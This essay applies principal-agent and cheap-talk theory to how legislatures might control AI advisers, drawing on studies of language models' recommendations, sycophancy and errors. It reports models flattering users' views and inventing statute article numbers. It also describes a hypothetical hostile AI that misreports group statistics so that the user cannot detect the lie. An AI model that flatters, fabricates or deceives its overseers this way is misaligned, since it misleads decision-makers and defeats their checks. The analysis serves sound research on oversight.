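# Expert agencies and legislatures as a model for controlling AI advisers

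## Agencies, legislatures and AI advisers

Legislatures leave much of the work of government to agencies whose staff understand it better than the legislators do. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of the result in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*. He wrote that any political master, whether a king, a parliament or a people with the power to hold referendums, is in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert". He argued that officials deliberately widen this gap. They keep their knowledge and intentions secret well beyond fields such as diplomacy, where secrecy has a function, and they resist parliament's own inquiries because a parliament is weaker when it is poorly informed. Even an absolute monarch could fail to control his officials. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees for the abolition of serfdom, the Prussian administration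 ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether Weber was right, and their answers bear on artificial intelligence (AI) advisers. These are AI systems whose analysis, options or recommendations people use when they make collective decisions, whether or not the systems can act themselves. If elected politicians cannot control officials who know more than they do, they seem unlikely to control an AI adviser with more expertise than those officials.

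Weber described several limits on officials' power. He pointed out that being indispensable does not make officials powerful, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies without being powerful. Princes gathered experts into councils and used them to check one another. A constitutional king often had more influence over his administration than an absolute one, because public criticism gave him a source of information besides his officials. Private firms knew their own business better than state officials did, since their mistakes cost them money.

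Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe two camps among later scholars. One holds that delegation to experts is abdication. The other holds that legislatures have ample means of control, because they screen appointees, set budgets and jurisdictions, reward helpful officials, and write the procedures that agencies must follow. In their view, both camps assumed what they needed to show. If a legislature keeps its power to reward and punish, delegation amounts to abdication exactly when officials hide so much about the consequences of their actions that legislators cannot tell the helpful ones from the harmful. Lupia and McCubbins think that Congress can often arrange to learn enough. Their framing is useful even to someone who doubts that, because it makes the dispute about democracy depend on what information legislators can get.

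### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and whoever carries it out an agent. Congress is a principal when it instructs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), its agent, to set a limit on fine particles in the air. A member of parliament is likewise a principal when she asks a language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text) to explain who would gain from a tax bill.

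The agent usually has information relevant to the decision that the principal lacks, which is called an information asymmetry. For example, the EPA's scientists know how much their estimate of deaths would change if they dropped one doubtful study, and the language model draws on more tax law than the member will ever read.

Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. Hidden information is what the agent knows but the principal cannot see when choosing an agent. It leads to adverse selection, in which the principal chooses badly because good and bad candidates look alike. A nominee to run the EPA, for example, may conceal that he thinks the whole programme is a mistake. Buyers of commercial language models see prices and general test scores, but Lucau and Voicu (2026) argue in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* that neither indicates how well a model will do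 legislative work. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is what the agent does unseen once it has the job. A pollution inspector may approve a plant he never visited, and a language model may cite an article of the tax code without having looked it up.

Agency loss is the shortfall between the result the principal gets and the one a fully informed and faithful agent would have given her, plus the effort and money she puts into monitoring and controlling the agent. At the EPA, it might be a limit that Congress would have rejected had it understood the evidence, plus the salaries of the committee staff who check the agency's calculations. For the member of parliament, it might be an amendment based on an article that does not exist, plus the hours her assistants spend verifying the rest.

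Lucau and Voicu apply this scheme to AI systems but also point to a misfit. The original theory assumed an agent with its own interests, which the principal could steer by contract and reward. They argue that a language model has no interests in that sense, and that its errors come from how its makers built it. They do not test this claim, and it may hold less well for later systems than for the ones they studied. If they are right, the theory can still describe what goes wrong, since that requires only an agent whose output departs systematically from what the principal wants, but many of its remedies depend on an agent that minds losing its budget or its post.

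### Deciding and signing

An agency may hold delegated power, so that its rule binds people unless someone overturns it, or it may only advise, so that nothing happens until a minister or a committee acts. Most AI advisers only advise, but they may still control decisions in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

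In their model, a principal and an agent face several projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. At least one project is disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both can investigate, and the principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it provided that their interests overlap enough for his choice to beat doing nothing. The agent therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a busy minister masters one file in ten and her officials master nine in ten, the officials decide 81% of the files, even though she signs them all.

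Vigilance also has a drawback in the model. The agent gets his preferred project only when the principal is uninformed, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to investigate himself. It is doubtful that this second result carries over to AI, because it depends on an agent who finds effort burdensome and hopes for something in return. The first result requires only that the principal know too little to refuse.

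In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that organisations buy for decision support. The vendor shapes such a system's recommendations by training it, the organisation by writing its standing instructions, and the employee by typing the question. The organisation and the employee can move the recommendation only within the behavioural feasible set, the range that the vendor's training left open.

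Park defines the set by asking the system the same question many times. The answers form a probability distribution over the options, and the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the one produced by a neutrally worded question. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, expressed in nats. If the system picks an option with probability *p* when nobody pushes it, its distribution must move by at least −½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)] before the majority of its answers can flip. That is about 0.51 nats when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a firm default is much harder to overturn than a mild preference.

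For the experiment, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, a food plant's contamination readings are legal but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor them or halt the line. Each system answered 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy, and competition. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, the last both before and after alignment, the further training vendors use to instil values such as honesty and safety. The last three columns below cover only the dilemmas in which a system favoured caution to begin with.

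| System | Dilemmas with a cautious default | Cautious answers, neutral wording | Cautious answers, under pressure | Recommendations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

Park interprets the low reversal rates as rigidity, but the average shifts complicate this a little. The pre-alignment Llama model started near an even split, so a shift of 15 percentage points was often enough to reverse its recommendation, whereas GPT-5 mini moved by 26 points and mostly stayed on the cautious side. All the pressure was against caution, and many managers would welcome an adviser that kept recommending a halt to the production line. The prompts were deliberately simple, so it is unclear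 how far a determined customer could have pushed the same systems.

The evidence on defaults is stronger. In a second experiment, Park had Llama rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions, both before and after alignment. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%; after alignment, the figures were 28% and 42%. Neither ordering is neutral, and a buyer who never asks about the ordering adopts the vendor's. If a parliamentary committee had such a system draw up options for a tax bill, it would keep formal authority over the bill, but some of the real authority would go to the company that trained the system. The committee may have no dealings with that company beyond a subscription.

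### AI advisers in government

Officials already use many such systems. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published the inventory in April 2026. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) cites 445 "high-impact" uses from the same inventory, about one in eight. OMB reserves that label for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people's rights or safety. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials have formal authority over these decisions because they sign them, but the systems may have real authority because they in effect make them.

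The total number of listed AI uses is a loose measure of how much advice the government takes from AI. It includes projects at every stage, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting, about half the total. The list includes summaries, predictive models and chatbots, but also software that only picks out text or patterns. The total may also miss uses, such as an analyst drafting a briefing with an office chatbot, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing each use. It excused the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from even that certification. Agencies must list each high-impact use individually, but FedScoop found wide variation in what they disclose under that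 heading.

These systems advise the executive, so they are one step further from the voters than a legislature's own advisers would be. Congress delegates to an agency, and the agency's staff consult a system that a company may have built. Lucau and Voicu tested language models on a legislature's work instead. They asked six commercial models to write the official explanatory memorandum for each of 15 bills from the Romanian parliament, on subjects such as labour and criminal law. Each model wrote five versions per bill, for a total of 450 texts. Another language model then compared each text with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5.

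Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness to the official text, while three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores also varied by bill. Proposals that carried out European Union directives or amended procedures averaged 4.53, while one that earmarked money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. On politically peculiar bills like this, the models gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the actual politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right, and its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Such mistakes are awkward for a legislator, who has no reason to check for them when the surrounding prose is competent.

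The study is small, and its scores look more exact than they are. Five attempts at the same bill are not independent tests, so the evidence is closer to 15 cases than to 450. No score from the judging model was below 3, and longer texts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56), which favoured the top three models because they wrote roughly twice as much as the others. The benchmark was the explanatory memorandum, which is the public case that a bill's sponsors make for it. Matching it shows that a model can reproduce official reasoning, but not that a legislator who relied on the model would vote more wisely. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models. The study does show that general-purpose commercial systems can produce a passable version of a document that legislators use, and that its faults are hard to spot by reading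 it.

Such errors are not hard to find, however, for someone who checks. A legislative assistant with a copy of the Romanian labour code can discover in an afternoon that a cited article does not exist. Most control of expert agencies has relied on someone who could check the experts' work. The capability gap, meaning how much better the agent is at the task than its overseers, is wide between a government pharmacologist and a senator, but the senator can consult other pharmacologists at universities and drug companies. Weber's defences work in the same way, because the rival expert in the council, the critic in the press and the firm that knows its own trade all know nearly as much as the official.

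An AI adviser far more capable than any human would have no human peers for legislators to consult. It might be easier to examine in other respects, as Park's method suggests, because it could be asked the same question fifty times without remembering the earlier times, which a committee cannot do with an official. The question for each tool that legislatures have developed is therefore whether it would control an agent of any ability, or has worked so far only because the gap between officials and legislators was modest and someone available could close it.

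## How far a legislature can trust better-informed advice

A legislator who cannot check an expert's claims can still learn from him if she knows which way he leans. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much she can learn from cheap talk, which is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable advice, in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. A legislator can verify a citation to the Romanian labour code, but a forecast of how many deaths a stricter pollution limit would prevent is mostly cheap talk, at least until years after the vote.

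### The cheap-talk model

Suppose a congressional committee must choose a limit on fine particles, on a scale from 0 (the loosest limit anyone proposes) to 1 (the strictest). An adviser from the EPA knows the health evidence and the committee does not. The "state" is the limit the committee would choose if it knew the evidence, and the committee considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The adviser always wants a slightly stricter limit, equal to the state plus a bias, *b*, of 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual limit and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

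He cannot credibly report the exact state. If the committee believed his numbers, he would add 0.1 to each of them. The committee would learn to subtract 0.1, he would start adding 0.2, and so on without end. A vaguer report can be credible, because the only way to exaggerate it is to make a large jump. Suppose that he says only whether the state is below or above some cut-point *t*. If he says "below", the committee's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, *t*/2. If he says "above", it is the middle of the upper one, (1 + *t*)/2. For him to be truthful on both sides of the cut-point, he must be indifferent between these two limits when the state is exactly *t*. He then wants *t* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

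*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], so *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cut-point is 0.3, and the committee chooses 0.15 if the adviser says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". If the state is 0.25, the adviser wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he truthfully says "below". If the state is 0.35, he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "above". This is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. An adviser with this bias would often say "above", which covers 70% of the possible states, so the committee learns little from it. "Below" goes against his bias and is much more precise.

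More messages would tell the committee more, but the adviser's bias rules them out. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) derive a general rule that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If three intervals add up to 1, the shortest must therefore be 1/3 − 4*b*, which is positive only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Even two messages fail once *b* reaches 0.25, because the cut-point ½ − 2*b* falls to zero. The adviser then says "above" whatever the evidence, and the committee learns nothing.

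These are the best outcomes the model allows. The model also always has another equilibrium, in which the committee ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing meaningful.

The committee still gains a lot by listening to a biased adviser whom nobody can check. When the committee knows only that the state lies in an interval of length *L*, its expected loss is *L*²/12. With no advice, *L* is 1 and the loss is about 0.083. With the two messages, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, a reduction of more than 60%.

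### Letting the adviser decide

The committee would do better still if it let him set the limit himself. He would choose the state plus 0.1 every time, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010, about a third of the loss under advice. Dessein (2002) made the general case for this in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* summarises his result as delegation beating cheap talk whenever informative talk is possible. In the two-message case, the loss is *b*² + 1/48 under advice and *b*² under delegation.

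| Bias *b* | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Loss if the committee decides on his advice | Loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The committee should decide alone only when *b*² exceeds 1/12, or when the bias is above about 0.29. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the adviser's advice is not worth hearing, but the committee still does better by letting him decide than by deciding alone. Distrust makes his advice vague, and the vagueness hurts the committee more than his bias would.

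Dessein also found that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes one exception to his main result, in which a minister hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, the senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports informative enough that the minister does better by keeping the decision.

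The less a principal knows, the more bias she should tolerate in an adviser. If the range of possible states were twice as wide, the threshold of 0.29 would double to 0.58. For a given bias, the case for delegation therefore gets stronger as the adviser's knowledge advantage grows. This result is uncomfortable for anyone thinking about highly capable AI, but it rests on demanding assumptions. The model assumes that the committee knows the size and direction of the bias, that the bias is the same in every state, and that the adviser can influence the committee's beliefs but not its goals. It also compares only full delegation with advice, although a committee could instead cap how strict a limit the adviser may set.

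Delegation also requires the committee to keep its word. If the adviser chooses 0.6, the committee can work out that the state is 0.5 and will be tempted to overrule him. An adviser who expects this will choose differently, and their exchange becomes cheap talk again.

### Why a legislature restricts its own amendments

Legislatures are also tempted to override their own committees, whose members usually know more about a bill than the rest of the chamber. The US House of Representatives has often barred itself from amending committee bills, even though it sets its own rules by majority vote. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argued that the House does this to get better information from its committees.

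In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the outcome of a law is the policy written in it plus a random shock, such as a poor harvest or a recession. The committee can do work to learn the shock in advance. The full chamber sees whether the committee did the work but not what it found. Under an open rule, the chamber may amend the bill freely, so the bill is only advice. The committee slants the bill, the chamber can draw only rough conclusions from it, and the committee often decides that so little influence does not justify the work. Under a closed rule, the chamber must either accept the bill or keep the status quo. The committee can then tilt the bill somewhat towards its own preferences, but it has a reason to do the work, and its bill reveals more of what it found. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the chamber gains from giving up its power to amend as long as the two sides' preferences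 are not extremely far apart and expertise does not take too much work to acquire.

They also explain how the House made such promises believable. It gave procedural powers to the Speaker, the Rules Committee and party leaders, who could hold members to a closed rule after the bill appeared. By 1900 the Speaker openly refused to let members speak unless he knew what they planned to bring up.

Part of this argument does not carry over to AI. A committee of legislators needs a reason to study a subject, but a language model has already been trained by the time anyone consults it, and a customer can pay for more analysis without giving up any influence over the result. A closed rule might still lead a strategic AI adviser to reveal more in its proposal. But it would protect legislators only if the status quo were tolerable, because otherwise they would have to accept nearly anything the adviser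 proposed.

### Language models in the cheap-talk game

Current language models do not behave like the adviser in the theory. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in that role, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. In each round, they gave the model a state, a bias between 0 and 0.12, and the rule for scoring its payoff, and the model then sent one message to a receiver. The models sent almost 40,000 messages in total.

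The models mostly reported the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, their messages conveyed about 82% of the information about the state, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Both figures are based on sorting the states into twenty equal bins. The pooled results exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which too often failed to follow the required format. The results were almost the same whether the instructions told a model to maximise its own payoff or stressed honesty.

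A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. This helps anyone who takes advice from such systems, but it may not last. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium contained, the four models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others never exceeded 0.5%. The reasoning models could evidently play the strategic game, but they did not do so unprompted.

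The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned from the models' other messages how reports related to true states. Legislators lack this advantage, since they rarely discover the true state and cannot read the adviser's bias in a prompt. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, so candour in a game with stated payoffs is weak evidence about a bias instilled by training.

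### When nobody knows the bias

Legislators can often guess an agency's bias from its mission, its staff and its past decisions. They have much less evidence about the bias of an AI adviser, whose aims may differ from theirs in ways that even its maker has not noticed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate to an agent if she is uncertain about both its beliefs and its values.

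They call delegation universal if the principal would rather let the agent choose than choose for herself in every decision problem under consideration. Their theorem sets a severe condition for this. The agent must share every preference between actions that the principal would have if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. The intuition is that if the two disagree about a pair of actions, delegation fails in a decision problem that offers only that pair.

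The condition is much weaker for a limited class of decisions, as one of the paper's examples shows. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely, and Alice may open it and keep what is inside. Its average value is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob can look into a different box and rule out one of the four amounts, but he feels gains and losses in proportion to their square roots, so a $400 loss matters only twice as much to him as a $100 gain. He opens the first box if he has ruled out the loss, as Alice would want, but he also opens it if he has ruled out the $25, when she would want it left shut.

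Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gains about $23 if she lets Bob decide and nothing if she decides alone. She would gain about $29 if Bob shared her values. His information is therefore worth having even though he is casual about large losses. Herrmann and colleagues still recommend delegation when Alice pays Bob a $50 fee, but with their payoffs she would then lose money on average. Even without a fee, she would lose by trusting him with some other boxes. If a box held −$400 and three amounts of $110, Bob would open it whatever he had ruled out, and she would lose $17.50 on average. The case for using him therefore depends on her knowing which boxes he will meet. A parliament might reasonably let an AI system choose the wording of routine amendments but refuse its help on a bill to regulate the company that made it.

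Herrmann and colleagues point out that a capable agent may also change which decisions arise, because it has options that the principal lacks. They call this its reach. Greater reach can justify delegating to an agent with somewhat different values if it leads to better opportunities, but it can also expose the principal to worse dangers than she would have faced on her own. A committee that has tested an adviser only on familiar bills will not have seen either effect.

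In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a starker uncertainty, in which the AI either shares the user's goal completely or wants the exact opposite, and the user does not know which. She controls only what information the AI sees. In their example, a medical treatment works for 40% of patients. The user gains 1 for each patient she rightly treats, loses 1 for each she wrongly treats, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated. She gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the AI reports what share of each group needs treatment. She treats a group if the reported share is at least half.

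Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger one does. A friendly AI reports this, and she gains 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Both reports imply that 40% of all patients need treatment, so she cannot detect the lie from her records. She treats the wrong group, which is 60% of all patients, and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

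The user can limit the damage by giving the AI an attribute that picks out a rarer group, just under 20% of patients. A hostile AI can still get that group treated wrongly. It cannot do the same to the remaining 80%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than the known total allows. The best result is now a gain of about 0.2, and the worst is a loss of about 0.2. For this example, Fudenberg and Liang's formulas imply full disclosure if the chance of hostility is below one in three, the rarer attribute if it is between one in three and one in two, and no disclosure above that. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, there is no middle option, and the user switches from full trust to none when the chance of hostility reaches one half.

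One half is a high tolerance for treachery, and it comes from treating right and wrong decisions as equally important. In the simpler case, where few patients need treatment, the threshold would fall to one in ten if a mistake did nine times as much harm as a success did good. The safeguard works only if the user has reliable totals from a source other than the AI. A finance committee could use it even against a very capable adviser if the committee had its own tax records rather than records from the same AI system, since even a skilled adviser could not contradict a figure the committee already had.

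### Advisers who agree too readily

An adviser with no stake in the policy can still mislead if he wants to look competent. Canice Prendergast called such people "yes men" in 1993. Suppose a legislator believes that a tax cut will cost $2 billion, and her adviser's analysis says $5 billion. If she judges advisers by how sensible they sound to her, he may report $3 billion. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, place Prendergast's theory among several in which advisers slant their reports towards what the listener already believes. Subtracting a known bias does not correct this slant, because its direction depends on the listener. The same adviser would give a colleague who expected $8 billion a figure that was too high.

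Language models have a similar tendency, known as sycophancy, which may come partly from their training. Companies often train a model by showing people two answers and rewarding the one they prefer. Hörner and Onuchic cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people making these comparisons favor answers that match the user's beliefs.

Their own model suggests that comparing answers need not have this effect. A judge with only a rough idea of the truth hears from an expert who knows it and a quack who knows nothing. If just one answer fits what she knows, she picks it. If both fit, she picks the more extreme one. This rule removes the expert's temptation to move his answer towards her view, so he tells the truth. If she instead tosses a coin when both fit, the temptation returns. The result requires that one adviser knows the answer and that the judge knows enough to catch some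 bad guesses. Often, neither condition would hold for a legislator choosing between two chatbots.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice changes what people do. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and stating support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some talked to an ordinary AI chatbot, and some talked to a version the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

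The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who used it moved away from their initial leanings on average, and the gap between the two sides narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the opposite effect was significant in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

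Sycophancy still had some effect. The more flattering version narrowed the gap less, leaving users about as divided as people who had no chatbot. Its users also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to build it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one on the market.

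In tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, most likely because the chatbot told people things they had not considered, even while it flattered them. But the participants had little reason to defend their first thoughts, whereas a legislator who has announced a position may ask a chatbot only for arguments to support it.

People's choices can also converge because they all hear from the same adviser. Questions of value have no right answer that could be used to check whether people have become better informed or have merely absorbed the adviser's preferences. Park found that alignment training shifted a model from putting shareholders first towards putting customers first. If most members of a parliament consulted that model about a company tax, their views might converge because they had all moved towards the vendor's views.

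## Policy drift and why it is hard to reverse

Laws are bargains among people who wanted different things, so when an agency departs from a law, some of the people who made the law may be pleased. This can make the departure hard to undo even when everyone can see it. Models of advice usually leave this out because they treat the legislature as one person who wants one thing.

### Drift and slack

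Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency moves policy away from what the enacting coalition agreed. In the United States, that coalition normally includes majorities in both chambers of Congress and the President. If they settle on a moderate limit for fine particles and the EPA writes a strict one, policy has drifted. Slack, by contrast, is too little effort, as when the EPA takes six years to write the moderate limit. More staff and money may cure slack, but they would help a drifting agency move policy away from the agreement faster.

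Policy can also drift because the politicians change. In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to coalitional drift, in which a new majority takes office and the agency follows it, so the earlier coalition loses its bargain even though the agency never disobeyed. They saw a trade-off between this and drift by the agency itself. An agency that answers closely to sitting politicians has little room to drift on its own, but it will follow whoever wins the next election. Sheltering it from politicians protects the bargain against later majorities but gives officials more freedom to depart from it. Scholars still dispute how the two kinds of drift are related.

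A law's effects can drift even when nobody changes it, as when inflation erodes a fixed fine. Callander and Krehbiel find that political institutions could in principle neutralise this kind of drift but rarely do so fully, because the legislators who control the agenda use it to extract concessions from the others. A summary of their model in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes delegation as the main way for a government to adapt. The freedom that lets an agency depart from a bargain may therefore also let it keep an old law working.

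### Why a correction may miss the original bargain

Congress often cannot restore a bargain even if it monitors the agency perfectly, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). In a simplified version of their argument, every possible policy is a point on a line. The House wants 2, the Senate wants 5 and the President wants 8, and each likes a policy less the further it is from its preferred point. They have agreed on a law at 5, and all three must consent to any change, leaving aside Congress's power to override a veto.

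Suppose the agency moves policy to 7. The House and Senate want it back at 5, but the President vetoes the bill because 7 is only 1 away from his favourite policy, while 5 is 3 away. No other bill can pass either, because any move away from 7 makes at least one of the three worse off. The same is true of any policy between 2 and 8. If the agency had moved policy to 3, the House would have blocked a return to 5.

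Suppose instead that the agency moves policy to 9. All three now want a correction, since each would prefer 8 to 9. But the President, who likes 8 best, will accept only points between 7 and 9, because anything below 7 is further from 8 than 9 is. The House and Senate can get 7 at best, and a President who bargains well will get something closer to 8. Policy therefore stays at least two points above the original 5, so an official who wanted it as high as possible would gain by defying the law openly and getting caught. All three would prefer 5 to leaving policy alone only if the agency moved it beyond 11.

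Something similar can happen in a single chamber that decides by majority vote. McCubbins and colleagues give an example with three legislators, here called Ann, Ben and Carla, who care both about how strict pollution rules are and about how far the rules favour established factories over new ones. Only Ann can propose bills, and she needs one more vote, so she makes a bargain with Ben. The agency then carries out a different policy, which becomes the starting point for any new bill. The best bill Ann can now pass is one that Carla supports, and it leaves Ann and Ben both worse off than their original bargain would have, although no one's preferences have changed.

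The argument about vetoes applies only when several people can block a law. If the Senate alone could legislate, it would return policy to 5, and a disciplined majority in a single-chamber parliament has nearly that power. The argument also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. An agency that misjudged the President might move policy too far and provoke a correction, though perhaps only a partial one.

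The model also covers only one round. McCubbins and colleagues say only that repeated dealings can produce more complicated patterns, but such dealings might make drift easier to reverse. A President who expects agencies to drift away from him as often as towards him could agree to restore every broken bargain if Congress did the same. Congress could also withhold something else he wants. He would be most tempted to break the agreement when a single departure was worth more to him than years of future cooperation.

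The three are also not equally exposed to policy drift. The President can dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without asking Congress, so he can respond if policy drifts to 3. Congress has no comparable way to respond if it drifts to 7. But because nobody knows in advance which way an agency will move, all three may prefer to restrict it beforehand. McCubbins and colleagues recommend doing so mainly through the procedures that agencies must follow.

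### The Clean Air Act

The main example is the Clean Air Act. Congress amended it in 1970 and told the EPA to set national standards for air quality. The EPA concluded that states whose air was cleaner than the standards required could let it get worse, as long as it still met them. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In 1972 a federal district court ordered the EPA to reject state plans that did not prevent "significant deterioration" in clean regions, and the order stood because the Supreme Court split evenly on it. In 1974 the EPA issued rules that sorted these regions into three classes. In the strictest class, almost any worsening counted as significant, while in the loosest the air could worsen until it just met the national standard.

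McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress never intended to forbid deterioration in air quality. The judge relied partly on a sentence in a Senate committee's report. They read that sentence as a request that polluters use the best available technology, not as a ban on deterioration. The Nixon administration proposed an amendment to remove the requirement, but it failed. In 1976 the House and Senate passed competing bills, but the session ended before the Senate could vote on a compromise. The law that passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 rules.

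On this account, the House had no reason to accept a return to the earlier policy. Many of its members represented industrial areas and feared that factories would close or move to regions with clean air, where pollution rules would cost them less. Strict rules for new plants everywhere made moving less attractive. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the responsible House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest. Nine of the 15 members of the corresponding Senate committee came from largely rural states, which stood to lose new industry.

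The case supports the theory less firmly than this suggests, because a court changed the policy. It shows at most that a change can be hard to reverse, and is little evidence of how often agencies cause such changes. McCubbins and colleagues do consider it plausible, though, that the EPA had wanted the requirement from the start and dropped it only after the administration intervened.

The Senate's votes also seem to conflict with what McCubbins and colleagues inferred about each chamber's wishes, partly from its members' constituencies. In 1976 Senator Frank Moss of Utah proposed postponing legislation on deterioration until a commission had studied it, and the Senate refused by 63 to 31. A similar amendment failed in the House by only 199 to 156, although the House was supposedly keener on the requirement. These votes are ambiguous, because the EPA's existing rules would have stayed in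 force during the study. The vote on a proposal by Senator William Scott of Virginia is less ambiguous. His proposal would have barred any federal standard stricter than the national ones during the study, in effect suspending the requirement, and the Senate rejected it by 74 to 17.

Perhaps most senators had favoured the policy in 1970 after all, or perhaps they came to favour it later. McCubbins and colleagues point out that a new policy can attract supporters before a legislature manages to reverse it, and by 1976 this policy's supporters had had four years to organise. If the policy survived because most senators favoured it, a veto was not the main obstacle, and a legislature with only one chamber might have kept the policy too.

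### Overseers who leave the work to one another

Vetoes protect drift because overseers disagree. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows that having several overseers can weaken control even when they want the same thing. In Gailmard's model, two congressional committees both benefit from an agency's project. They see what it costs, but they cannot tell whether a high cost means the job was difficult or the agency made little effort to save money. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal how difficult the job was. The committees follow each other's hearings and reports, so both learn whatever either one finds out.

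Suppose knowing the truth is worth $100,000 to each of two committees. A fully reliable audit costing $150,000 would be worth buying jointly, but neither committee would buy it alone. At $80,000, one would pay and the other would benefit for free. At $250,000, the audit would not be worth buying. The committees therefore audit too little only when the price is between $100,000 and $200,000. A chairman who expects good publicity from exposing waste will pay more, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

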